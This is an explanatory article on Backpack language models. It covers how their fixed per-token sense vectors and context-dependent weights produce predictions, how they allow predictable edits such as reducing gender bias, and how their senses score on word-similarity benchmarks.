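# Backpack language models and their non-contextual sense vectors

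## Word vectors, next-token scores and the difficulty of editing a language model

A Backpack is a neural language model that stores several fixed vectors for every item in its vocabulary and predicts the next piece of text from a weighted sum of those vectors. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Backpack Language Models* as an alternative to the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. They wanted a model that people could inspect and change at the level of single words without giving up much accuracy. Such changes are hard to make in an ordinary language model.

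### From text to scores

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their hypothetical model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "of" and "wasn't" very low probabilities. To generate text, a program draws a word according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

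Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model runs. Most common English words are one token each, but text in other languages tends to be split into smaller pieces. In the textbook's example, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. The first Backpacks used the tokenizer from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

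The model stores a list of $d$ numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In the largest models that Hewitt and colleagues trained, $d$ is 768. The embeddings form a matrix $E$ with one row per token, and the model's first step is to look up the rows for the tokens in its input. Training adjusts these numbers, along with all the others in the network, so that the model gives higher probability to text that people wrote.

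At the other end, the network computes a single vector $h$, also of length $d$, and multiplies it by an output matrix to score each of the 50,257 candidates for the next token. Each raw score, or logit, is the dot product of $h$ with that token's vector in the matrix. The output matrix could be separate from the embeddings, but Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* that designers more commonly "tie" the two, using $E$ for both jobs. The row for "he" then both represents "he" as an input and is used to score it as the next token. Backpacks also tie their matrices.

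A function called softmax turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v}}$$

The denominator is a sum over the whole vocabulary, and it cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the ratio of $p(\text{he})$ to $p(\text{she})$ is $e^{u_{\text{he}} - u_{\text{she}}}$. A lead of 2 logits makes "he" about 7.4 times as probable as "she", whatever the logits of the other 50,255 tokens are. Adding a fixed amount to the gap between two logits therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which makes logits convenient for measuring the effect of an edit.

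Researchers usually judge the predictions as a whole by perplexity. They run the model on text that it did not see in training, take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that really came next, average these, flip the sign and exponentiate:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Hewitt and colleagues trained a Transformer with 124 million parameters (trained numbers) for comparison, and its perplexity on held-out web text was 20.2. Perplexities can be compared only when they are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer, since a long token is generally harder to predict than a short one.

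### How a Transformer uses context

A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, but its contribution to the meaning varies with context. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" refers to the chicken. If the ending is changed to "too wide", "it" refers to the road. A Transformer starts from the fixed embeddings, adds information about word order, and then revises the vector at each position in a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks.

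Within a block, attention carries information from one position to another. From the current vector at position $i$ the network computes a query $q_i$, and from the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It compares the query with each key by a dot product, and a softmax over the results gives weights that are never negative and sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

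$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the queries and keys. For the word "it" in the chicken sentence, most of the weight should go to "chicken" and "road". A block runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices for making queries, keys and values.

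The block's feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. In the textbook version, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces every negative number in the result with zero, and multiplies by another matrix. The network keeps a running vector at each position. It rescales a copy of this vector to a standard size before attention and again before the feed-forward layer, and adds the output of each to the running vector. After the last block, the network rescales the running vector at the final position once more to get the $h$ that yields the logits.

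### The sentence about the CEO

Hewitt and colleagues open their paper by asking whether "he" or "she" comes next after the prefix "The CEO believes that". A model trained on ordinary text tends to give "he" the higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin use nearly the same sentence, "The professor said that he", to show how a model could learn such an association just by predicting words. The bias seems to come from the word "CEO", because replacing it with "nurse" reverses the preference. A good fix would therefore apply to the word "CEO" itself and work in every sentence that contains it, including those nobody thought to test.

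The natural place for the repair is the row of $E$ that belongs to "CEO". Suppose an engineer subtracts a direction associated with men from that row. The model predicts the pronoun from the vector at "that", two positions later, so the change can reach the prediction only through attention. In the first block, the edited embedding produces a different value and a different key, so later positions take different information from "CEO" and give it more or less weight. The edit also changes the quantity that the rescaling step divides by.

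The feed-forward layer then cuts off negative values at zero, so the effect of the edit depends on each unit's original input. If the edit lowers a unit's input by 1, the output drops from 3 to 2 where the input was 3, drops by only 0.4 where it was 0.4, and doesn't change where it was −2. The original input depends in turn on what attention has gathered from the rest of the sentence. After a dozen blocks, the same subtraction may lower the score of "he" a good deal in one sentence and hardly at all in another, and it may disturb predictions that have nothing to do with gender. When the embeddings are tied, the edited row is also used to score "CEO" as a candidate for the next token, so the edit changes how often the model writes the word.

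Hewitt and colleagues tried an edit of this kind on their 124-million-parameter Transformer, adapting a method that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had published in 2016 for word vectors. They took the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she" as the gender direction and removed it from the embeddings of profession words. On average, the more likely pronoun was 7.02 times as probable as the other before the edit and 6.72 times as probable after it. This small reduction doesn't prove that the nonlinear layers are to blame, because the difference between two pronouns is only a rough guess at how an embedding encodes gender, and a better-aimed edit might have done more. But an engineer would still have to run the model on a new sentence to find out what the edit does there.

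### Fixed vectors before the Backpack

Vectors that don't change with the sentence, which researchers call static, are much older than this problem. The best-known are those of word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013. It learns one vector per word from a large body of text. One version averages the vectors of the words around a gap and predicts the missing word from the average, while another starts from the word and predicts its neighbours. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, and arithmetic on the vectors captures some relations. For example, "brother" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "sister". Anything learned about a static vector holds wherever the word occurs, which is the property the engineer with the CEO problem wants.

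The drawback is that a word with several meanings gets only one vector. *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space* (Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of "plant", whose vector is roughly an average over biology, manufacturing and power generation. This also distorts the positions of other words. If "pollen" and "refinery" are both close to "plant", they can't be far from each other, because the distance between them is at most the sum of their distances to "plant".

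*Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning* (Reisinger and Mooney, 2010) proposed giving each word several vectors, three years before word2vec. The method collects a word's occurrences in a large corpus, describes each occurrence by the words in a ten-word window around it, clusters these descriptions, and averages each cluster into a "prototype" vector. It can then pick the prototype closest to the word's context in a given sentence. For "cell" in a sentence about a prisoner, the most similar word was "protein" with the usual single vector and "incarcerated" with the clustered version.

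With vectors built from Wikipedia, the correlation with human ratings of 353 word pairs rose from 0.53 for one vector per word to 0.76 for 20 clusters. The gain nearly vanished with another way of weighting the context words (0.54 against 0.56). Human judges preferred the clustered version's synonyms when a word appeared in one of its rarer meanings, but had no significant preference when it appeared in its common meaning, which the single vector already represented well enough. Reisinger and Mooney didn't expect each cluster to correspond to a dictionary meaning. One cluster for "position" contained text about hurricanes and had neighbours such as "winds" and "gust".

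When clustering comes before averaging, later training of the vectors can't improve the clusters. Neelakantan and colleagues therefore extended word2vec to cluster occurrences and learn vectors at the same time. Their program averages the vectors of the words surrounding an occurrence, finds which of the word's existing clusters is closest to that average, and updates only the word's vector for that cluster. With three vectors per word, "apple" separated into one near "pear" and "honey", another near "microsoft" and "sony", and a third near "macintosh" and "ibm". A variant doesn't fix the number of vectors and creates a new one whenever a context is too different from all the existing clusters. Training on nearly a billion tokens took about six hours on one machine, compared with a week for an earlier method by Eric Huang and colleagues.

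None of these vectors could have helped with the CEO sentence, since they were not part of the model that chose the pronoun. As Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) write in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, the older senses are outside the language model, and a similarity rule selects them one at a time. People used them to compare words or as input to other systems. Editing one could correct a list of synonyms, but once another network had processed the vector, the vector's effect was as hard to trace as any other embedding's. Finding word senses in raw text is still difficult. Skianis and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Mosolova and colleagues in which methods based on modern language models fail to beat the trivial assumption that every dictionary headword has one sense.

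A Backpack contains $k$ fixed sense vectors for each token, 16 in most of the original experiments, which need not match dictionary senses. The trunk of the model, a Transformer, still processes the whole context through its nonlinear layers, but it produces only sense weights, which set how much each sense vector of each token in the context contributes to a sum. That sum replaces $h$ and goes straight to the output matrix. The logits are therefore a weighted sum of contributions from individual sense vectors, a property that Hewitt and colleagues call log-linear. If the engineer changes one sense vector of "CEO" and leaves the trunk alone, the weights for a given context stay the same, and the logits shift by a fixed pattern across the vocabulary, multiplied by a single weight. The context can make that shift larger or smaller, or cancel it, but in the original design it can't turn a decrease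 in the logit for "he" into an increase.

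## How a Backpack computes a prediction

A Backpack adds up fixed vectors using weights that depend on the context. Let $x_1, \dots, x_i$ be the tokens so far, and let $C(x)_\ell$ be sense vector number $\ell$ of token $x$. When the model predicts from position $i$, it gives sense $\ell$ of the token at position $j$ the sense weight $\alpha_{\ell ij}$. The vector that takes the place of the Transformer's $h$ is then

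$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

Hewitt and colleagues chose the name because a backpack is a more orderly kind of bag. Older "bag-of-words" models also represent a text as a sum of word vectors, but they ignore word order, whereas a Backpack's sense weights depend on it.

This definition does not specify how a model obtains the vectors and the weights. In the Backpack language models of 2023, the trunk computes the weights from the whole text, while a small separate network computes each token's vectors from that token alone. The sizes below are for the largest of these models, which has about 170 million parameters.

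### From a token to its sense vectors

The model first looks up the embedding of each token in the text. A feed-forward network then turns that embedding into all of the token's sense vectors at once:

$$C(x) = \text{FF}(E_x)$$

Here $E_x$ is the row of $E$ for token $x$. The output is 12,288 numbers, which the model splits into 16 vectors of length 768. The network receives only $E_x$, not the neighbouring tokens or the token's position, so "nurse" gets the same 16 vectors in every sentence.

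The network first passes the embedding through a feed-forward layer that expands it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinks it back to 768. A second layer expands the result to 3,072 again and then to the full 12,288. The network also includes rescaling steps, one of which Hewitt and colleagues left in by accident because it was in their code base. These layers are as nonlinear as the ones that made the "CEO" edit in the Transformer so unpredictable. The nonlinearity causes no such problem here, because the network processes each token in isolation and always produces the same output for it.

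The shared network that computes the sense vectors has only about 46 million parameters, as Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*. Most of them are in the last matrix, which turns 3,072 numbers into 12,288. Storing the sense vectors in a table and training them directly would be simpler, but the table would hold about 618 million numbers, five times as many as the trunk has parameters. It would need 16 vectors for each of 50,257 tokens, or 804,112 vectors of 768 numbers each.

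The same matrices produce sense 10 for every token in the vocabulary, so tokens with similar embeddings tend to get similar sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is why a given sense index tends to play a similar role across many words.

After training, the table becomes practical. An engineer can run the network once on every token and store the results. A graphics processor then needs to hold only the vectors of the tokens in the text it is processing.

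### From the context to the sense weights

The trunk runs the same embeddings through 12 Transformer blocks and produces a vector $h_j$ at every position. A Backpack uses these vectors only to compute the sense weights, whereas an ordinary language model would compute its logits from the last one.

For each sense $\ell$ there is one matrix $Q^{(\ell)}$ for making queries and another, $K^{(\ell)}$, for making keys. The queries and keys have length $m = 768/16 = 48$, and the weights are

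$$\alpha_{\ell ij} = \text{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{(Q^{(\ell)} h_i)\cdot(K^{(\ell)} h_j)}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

A Backpack weights its sense vectors the way an attention head weights its values, with one head per sense. The sense vectors $C(x_j)_\ell$ are fixed, whereas a Transformer head computes its values from vectors that earlier blocks have already mixed with context.

The softmax runs separately for each sense, so each sense's weights sum to one over the positions in the text. The total weight therefore equals the number of senses, $k$, regardless of the text's length. In the 16-sense model, it is always 16. The trunk can shift the weight of sense 10 from one token to another, but it can't move weight from sense 10 to sense 3. Even if no token in the text has a useful sense 10, the weights for that sense still sum to one. When the text consists of a single token, all the weights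 equal one, and the prediction comes from the plain sum of that token's sense vectors, whatever the trunk computes.

The model then multiplies $o_i$ by the output matrix, as a Transformer does with $h$, so the logit of a candidate $w$ is

$$u_w = E_w \cdot o_i$$

Unlike a Transformer, a Backpack doesn't rescale its final vector before this multiplication. The scaling factor would depend on the whole sum, so rescaling would make the logits a nonlinear function of the sense vectors, as Skianis and colleagues note. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) found their Backpacks harder to train stably than comparable Transformers. They attribute this to the missing rescaling, which they say allowed a poor batch of text to change the sense vectors drastically.

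The trunk can be any network that produces a weight for every sense and position. Hewitt and colleagues mention older recurrent networks and newer state-space models, which process a text one token at a time, as possible replacements for the Transformer.

### An example with two words and two senses

Suppose a Backpack with only two senses per token has read "my nurse". The numbers in this example are invented. For sense 1, the trunk gives "my" a weight of 0.4 and "nurse" a weight of 0.6. For sense 2, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying a sense vector by the output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The table includes only "she", "he" and "said", and each cell shows the sense weight multiplied by the score.

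| Token and sense | she | he | said |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my", sense 1 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| "nurse", sense 1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| "my", sense 2 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |
| "nurse", sense 2 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 |
| Logit | 2.2 | −0.2 | 2.2 |

The logit of "she" is 2.4 higher than that of "he", so "she" is $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, times as probable. The whole gap comes from sense 2 of "nurse". Sense 1 of "nurse" raises both logits equally, and "my" adds nothing to either.

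To reduce the bias, an engineer can multiply sense 2 of "nurse" by one half. This halves every number in its row, so the pronouns' logits become 1.4 and 0.2, and the odds fall to $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. Removing the vector leaves both logits at 0.6, which makes the pronouns equally likely. The engineer can calculate all this from the table without rerunning the trunk, because the trunk never receives the sense vectors.

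In a different sentence, the trunk might give sense 2 of "nurse" a weight of only 0.3. The sense would then add 0.9 to the gap between the pronouns, and halving the vector would reduce that gap by 0.45, compared with 1.2 in "my nurse".

### Dividing a logit among the senses

The table works because the computation after the trunk contains only multiplication and addition. Substituting the formula for $o_i$ into the formula for the logit gives

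$$u_w = E_w \cdot \sum_{j \le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell \;=\; \sum_{j \le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\,\big(E_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big)$$

Each term on the right is what one sense of one token in the context contributes to the logit. The four tokens of "The CEO believes that" give 64 terms, which add up exactly to the logit because the output layer adds no constant.

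The part in brackets is the score that a sense of token $x_j$ gives to the candidate $w$. It depends only on those two tokens and the sense index. Sun and Hewitt describe a sense's scores over the whole vocabulary as its meaning, and the sense weight as the importance of that meaning in a given context. Sorting the scores gives the sense lens, which lists the tokens that a sense raises or lowers most. Researchers use it to find out what trained senses contain.

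A sense weight multiplies a known vector, and the product then goes through only a sum and one matrix to reach the logits. In an ordinary Transformer, nonlinear layers process the attention-weighted result before it reaches the logits, so researchers have argued since at least 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output.

Other designs also split each logit into a sum of contributions. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a module after the Transformer rebuilds the final vector as a sum of contributions from concepts, and only that sum reaches the output layer. Each concept's effect on a logit is therefore exact, as each word's is in a Backpack. The difference is that these contributions come from concepts the network has detected, rather than from particular words in the text.

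### What an attribution leaves unexplained

The division is exact for logits but not for probabilities. If "she", "he" and "said" were the whole vocabulary in the "my nurse" example, their probabilities would be about 0.48, 0.04 and 0.48. Removing sense 2 of "nurse" would raise the probability of "said" to 0.71, even though this sense contributed nothing to the logit of "said". The softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, so the probability of "said" rises when the pronouns' combined probability falls.

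A large contribution can also be irrelevant. Sense 1 of "nurse" adds 0.6 to the logit of each pronoun, so it does not affect the choice between them. In *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a Stanford student project that Hewitt mentored, Chen and Kim therefore subtract the attributions for one candidate from those for another. The log odds of two tokens equal the difference between their logits, so these differences in attribution add up exactly to the log odds. For the text "The nurse came into the room. When", the plain attributions tended to highlight the token just before the prediction, while the contrast between "she" and "he" highlighted "nurse".

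Even the contrast takes the sense weights as given. The trunk computes them in 12 nonlinear blocks, which are as hard to follow as those of any other Transformer. Chen and Kim found a clear case in the sentence "the authors laugh and smile". The last word should be "smile" rather than "smiles" because "authors" is plural, but the sense vectors of "the" made the largest contributions to the difference between the two forms' scores. Those vectors are the same in "the author" and "the authors", so they can't encode whether the noun is plural. One sense of "the" lowers the scores of plural verbs, and the trunk weights it differently depending on the noun.

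To see how much the weights matter, Chen and Kim swapped them between singular and plural versions of the same sentence. They kept the tokens and sense vectors of a singular sentence, such as "the author laughs and", but used the weights that the trunk had computed for the plural version. The model then preferred the plural verb in all 20 sentences of this form. The reverse swap changed the verb in 13 of 20 plural sentences. The effect was weaker in simple sentences with one verb, where plural weights changed 7 of 20 predictions and singular weights changed only one, so the noun's own sense vectors evidently matter too. The model was also better at plural sentences before the swap, and Chen and Kim acknowledge that a general bias towards plural verbs could partly explain why plural weights had the larger effect.

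If an engineer removes a gendered sense from "nurse", the trunk still receives the word as input, so "nurse" could still increase the weight on a gendered sense of another word nearby. The attributions would then show a contribution from the other word, but not the influence of "nurse" on its weight.

Changing a sense vector directly leaves every sense weight for a given text unchanged. Changing the embedding of "nurse" would also change the trunk's input, and changing the shared network would alter the senses of other words. In their 2024 work on model editing, Hewitt and colleagues froze everything that computes the weights and trained separate corrections for the few vectors they wanted to change.

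After an edit, the weights stay the same only as long as the text does. If the edit leads the model to generate "he" instead of "she", the trunk receives "he" as input from then on, and all the later weights may differ. An engineer can therefore calculate how an edit affects the next token, but has to run the model to see how it affects a whole paragraph.

### Removing the largest contributions

Skianis and colleagues tested attributions in small Backpacks of about 70 million parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia articles. These included the original softmax Backpack and their differential Backpack, whose sense weights can be negative but whose logits are still a plain weighted sum. They chose 300 positions in held-out text and ranked every sense-position pair by its contribution to the logit of the correct next token. Then they removed each of the ten largest contributions in turn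 and compared the change in the logit with the attribution.

The typical error was about one part in a million. The algebra guarantees a match, so the small error mainly confirms that the program computes what the formula describes. The same comparison produced large errors in variants that put a nonlinear layer after the sum.

Removing all ten contributions together was more informative, because no formula fixes in advance how much a prediction depends on its ten largest terms. In the differential Backpack, this lowered the log-probability of the correct token by 3.7 nats (natural-log units), making the token about 42 times less probable. In the softmax Backpack, the drop was 3.5 nats, a factor of about 33. Removing ten random contributions lowered the log-probability by only 0.01 nats. These models read up to 512 tokens with 16 senses each, so a prediction can have up to 8,192 contributions.

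Skianis and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping only the ten largest contributions. The log-probability of the correct token fell by 1.2 nats in the differential Backpack and 1.4 in the softmax Backpack, compared with more than 7 when they kept only ten random contributions. The largest contributions were bound to matter more than random ones, but people can apparently learn a good deal about where a prediction came from with only ten terms. The thousands of smaller contributions still matter together, since a loss of 1.2 nats cuts the probability to less than a third.

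### Which other models are Backpacks

Two older designs fit the definition. The version of word2vec that predicts a missing word from the average of its neighbours is a Backpack with one sense per token. With $n$ neighbours, each sense weight is $1/n$:

$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, C(x_j)_1$$

The neighbours here lie on both sides of the gap, which the general definition allows. Only a model that generates text from left to right has to limit the sum to earlier tokens. Since all the weights are equal, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same vector. A Backpack language model can give them different vectors because its trunk can weight the same sense vectors differently in each sentence.

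A single layer of attention is also a Backpack, if it reads plain embeddings. Head $\ell$ multiplies each embedding by a value matrix $V^{(\ell)}$, adds the results with its attention weights, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $O^{(\ell)}$. The order of these steps makes no difference, so the head is adding up vectors of the form

$$C(x)_\ell = O^{(\ell)} V^{(\ell)} E_x$$

which depend only on the token. Skianis and colleagues checked this rewriting against a real attention layer, and the relative error was about two parts in ten million.

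A full Transformer can't be rewritten this way. From the second block on, attention operates on vectors that already contain information from other tokens, and feed-forward layers then process these mixtures nonlinearly. Suppose a unit replaces negative numbers with zero and receives 2 from one token and −1 from another. It adds them and outputs 1. If it processed the two inputs separately, the outputs would be 2 and 0, which add up to 2, so there is no straightforward way to say how much of the 1 each token supplied. The deep averaging network, a text classifier from 2015, also doesn't qualify, because it applies nonlinear layers to the average of the word vectors.

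Skianis and colleagues measured how far a Transformer is from Backpack form. They treated all 112 heads of a 14-layer model as if each were adding up fixed vectors, and tried to rebuild the model's output from these vectors alone. The remaining error was 85% as large as the output. A Backpack contains a Transformer like this as its trunk, but the sense vectors don't pass through it on the way to the logits.

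Generalized additive models, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1986, are too simple to be Backpacks in this sense. Such a model transforms each input on its own, adds the results, and applies a final function $\Phi$ such as a softmax:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \Phi\big(r_1(x_1) + \dots + r_n(x_n)\big)$$

In an additive model, the contribution $r_2(x_2)$ of the second token depends on that token alone, so plots of the functions $r_1, \dots, r_n$ describe the model completely. "Nurse" as the second word would add the same amount to the logit of "she" in every text, even one that later calls the nurse Robert. A Backpack also adds up one contribution per input, but it multiplies each by a weight that depends on all the other inputs. Hewitt and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to build an additive language model, and they expected that one without context-dependent weights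 would not be expressive enough.

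## What the sense vectors learn to encode

A Backpack is trained only to predict the next token, and nothing specifies what each sense vector should contain, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each of a token's 16 vectors does. Most of what they know comes from Hewitt and colleagues' 170-million-parameter model, which is publicly available as Backpack-GPT2. It was trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of English web pages. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Backpack-GPT2* says the model is intended for research and is not fit for production use.

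### Reading a sense through its scores

The sense lens ranks the vocabulary by $E\,C(x)_\ell$, the scores that a sense vector contributes to the logits before weighting. No separately trained tool stands between the vector and the reading. For "science", five of the 16 senses have these highest-scoring tokens:

| Sense of "science" | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| 3 | fiction, fictional, Fiction, literacy, denial |
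| 7 | replication, citation, Hubble, reprodu, Discovery |
| 8 | clones, experiments, mage, experiment, rats |
| 9 | religion, rology, hydra, religions, nec |
| 10 | settled, sett, settle, unsett, Sett |

Most of these senses have an obvious source in web text. Sense 3 contains words that directly follow "science", as in "science fiction" and "science denial". Sense 10 fits the phrase "the science is settled", and its odd entries are pieces of longer words that the tokenizer splits, such as "unsettled". Sense 8 is about laboratory work. Sense 9 associates science with religion, but its entries "hydra" and "nec" have no clear explanation.

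The same sense index often has a similar role for other tokens. Hewitt and colleagues gave labels to four of them:

| Sense index and label | Token | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12, relatedness | quickly | quick, quickest, quick, quicker, fast |
| 12, relatedness | believe | belief, Belief, beliefs, believing, believe |
| 3, next word piece | pizza | cutter, tracker, iol, makers, maker |
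| 3, next word piece | interest | rate, rates, groups, waivers, waiver |
| 14, verb objects and noun modifiers | build | bridges, wall, lasting, ig, rapport |
| 14, verb objects and noun modifiers | importance | maintaining, wellbeing, teamwork, plurality, upholding |
| 7, proper-noun associations | Apple | macOS, iCloud, Siri, iOS, tv |
| 7, proper-noun associations | Messi | Messi, Argentina, Mess, Barcelona, iesta |

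"Quick" appears twice because the GPT-2 vocabulary has separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space. "Iol" follows "pizza" in "pizzaiolo", a pizza maker, and "iesta" is the end of "Iniesta", the name of Messi's former teammate at Barcelona. Sense 14 of a verb raises the probability of the verb's objects, such as "bridges" or "rapport" for "build". For a noun, it raises the probability of words from phrases attached to the noun, such as "teamwork" in "the importance of teamwork".

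The role of sense 3 also fits how the trunk uses it. Chen and Kim noticed that the trunk often puts a high weight on sense 3 of the token immediately before the prediction, where a set of likely continuations is most useful.

The labels describe the senses only loosely. Hewitt and colleagues chose them after reading the lists, and they illustrate each with only three or four tokens. Sense 10 raises the score of "settled" for the word "science" but contains gendered pronouns for many professions, and no single role covers both. The sense numbers are arbitrary results of training. In a Backpack with 64 senses, Chen and Kim found the gender content in sense 44.

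### What a top-five list leaves out

Hewitt and colleagues warn that their lists show only a small part of a sense's possible uses. Each list contains five tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the vocabulary, but the sense also scores the other 50,252.

The tokens at the bottom of the ranking can matter as much as those at the top. Lowering the score of "were" by 2 changes the odds between "was" and "were" as much as raising the score of "was" by 2. For example, sense 10 of "developer" gives "She" a score of −15.27, which a list of top tokens would not show.

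Chen and Kim found that the negative scores of common function words encode a good deal of grammar. The tokens that sense 5 of "the" lowers most include "were", "have", "remain" and "admit", all verb forms that go with plural subjects. Sense 9 of "the" lowers adjectives and similar words such as "few", "better" and "strong", and sense 9 of "and" lowers past-tense verbs such as "drew", "danced" and "nodded". The highest-scoring tokens for sense 3 of "the" ("slightest", "same", "entirety", "rest", "latter") give no sign that the word's vectors help to choose between "laugh" and "laughs".

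They then tested this interpretation of sense 5 of "the" by multiplying its vector by factors between −0.5 and 2. The model had to choose the second verb in sentences such as "the author laughs and smiles". Larger factors made singular verbs more likely and smaller factors made plural verbs more likely, as expected from the negative scores. The effect was clear in short sentences and also appeared in longer ones. Changing the other senses of "the" had a weaker effect, and changing the senses of the subject noun had very little effect.

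A ranking also doesn't show how the scores are distributed. When Chen and Kim plotted the scores of content words such as "sports" and "man", they got bell curves. Several senses of "and" and "the" had lopsided distributions or more than one peak, and the scores of 50 plural nouns clustered around a peak or in a tail. Chen and Kim hypothesize that these peaks and tails correspond to grammatical classes. If so, some senses of "the" shift a whole class of words by a moderate amount, and five examples from either end of the ranking would describe that effect poorly.

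The list for one sense also omits the effects of the token's other senses, which may push the same candidate in the opposite direction. The lens describes only one term of the sum, so other terms can cancel out a high score.

### Testing senses against human judgements of similarity

Hand-picked lists can make almost any vector look meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also ran a standard test of word vectors, which checks whether words that people consider similar have similar vectors. They measured similarity with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For sense $\ell$ of tokens $x$ and $x'$, this is

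$$\text{Sim}_\ell(x,x') = \frac{C(x)_\ell \cdot C(x')_\ell}{\lVert C(x)_\ell\rVert\,\lVert C(x')_\ell\rVert}$$

They also tried a stricter measure, the lowest cosine over all 16 senses:

$$\text{Sim}_{\min}(x,x') = \min_{\ell}\,\text{Sim}_\ell(x,x')$$

Two tokens get a high value only if they are alike in every sense. The idea is that near-synonyms should be alike in all their uses, while words that only share a topic should differ in at least one.

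Each test is a list of word pairs that people have rated. The score is the Spearman correlation between two rankings of the pairs, one by the model's cosine similarity and one by the average human rating. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated.

SimLex-999 is in one respect the hardest of the four tests, because it is designed to measure similarity separately from association (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014), and vectors learned from words that occur together tend to pick up both. *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) illustrates the difference with "car" and "automobile", which are similar, and "car" and "road", which are only related. The test has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs, and about 50 people rated each pair. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) gives the correlation between raters as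 0.67, so people don't agree very closely on the ratings.

Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2016) collected similarity ratings for 3,500 verb pairs in *SimVerb-3500* because earlier research had paid verbs little attention. WordSim-353 mixes similarity with relatedness. Each of its 353 pairs has ratings from 13 to 16 people, according to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025). RG-65, from 1965, has only 65 pairs, all nouns.

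Hewitt and colleagues compared the Backpack with word2vec and with the embedding matrices of three Transformers: their own 124-million-parameter model, the largest GPT-2, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021. They also listed the best specialized methods for word similarity at the time.

| Vectors | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
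| Transformer, 124 million parameters | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.523 | 0.418 | 0.670 | 0.706 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, minimum over senses | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
| Best specialised method, one vector per word | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.835 | 0.764 |
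| Best specialised method, several vectors per word | 0.605 | 0.528 | not given | 0.807 |

The minimum gave the Backpack's best result on SimLex-999 but its worst on WordSim-353. This is roughly to be expected, since people rate related pairs like "car" and "road" higher on WordSim-353, and such words differ in many of their uses.

Sense 12 matched or beat the embeddings of both larger models on three of the four tests. On the fourth, RG-65, GPT-J scored 0.766 and sense 12 scored 0.754. RG-65 has only 65 word pairs, so the sampling error of a correlation this high is about 0.05, and a gap of 0.012 is weak evidence that GPT-J is better.

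Sense 14 had the Backpack's best score on verbs, ahead of the best specialised method with one vector per word. Verbs are a known weakness of word vectors. In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained word2vec on Wikipedia with separate vectors for different parts of speech, such as the verb "run" and the noun "run". This raised the score on SimVerb-3500 by only 0.016 to 0.033, to 0.37 with vectors of length 300. The neighbouring words used in training also mattered. When they trained vectors on text containing only verbs, putting the adverbs back helped more than adding the same number of random words. Neighbouring words may also explain sense 14's score, since verbs with similar meanings tend to take the same objects, but nobody has shown this.

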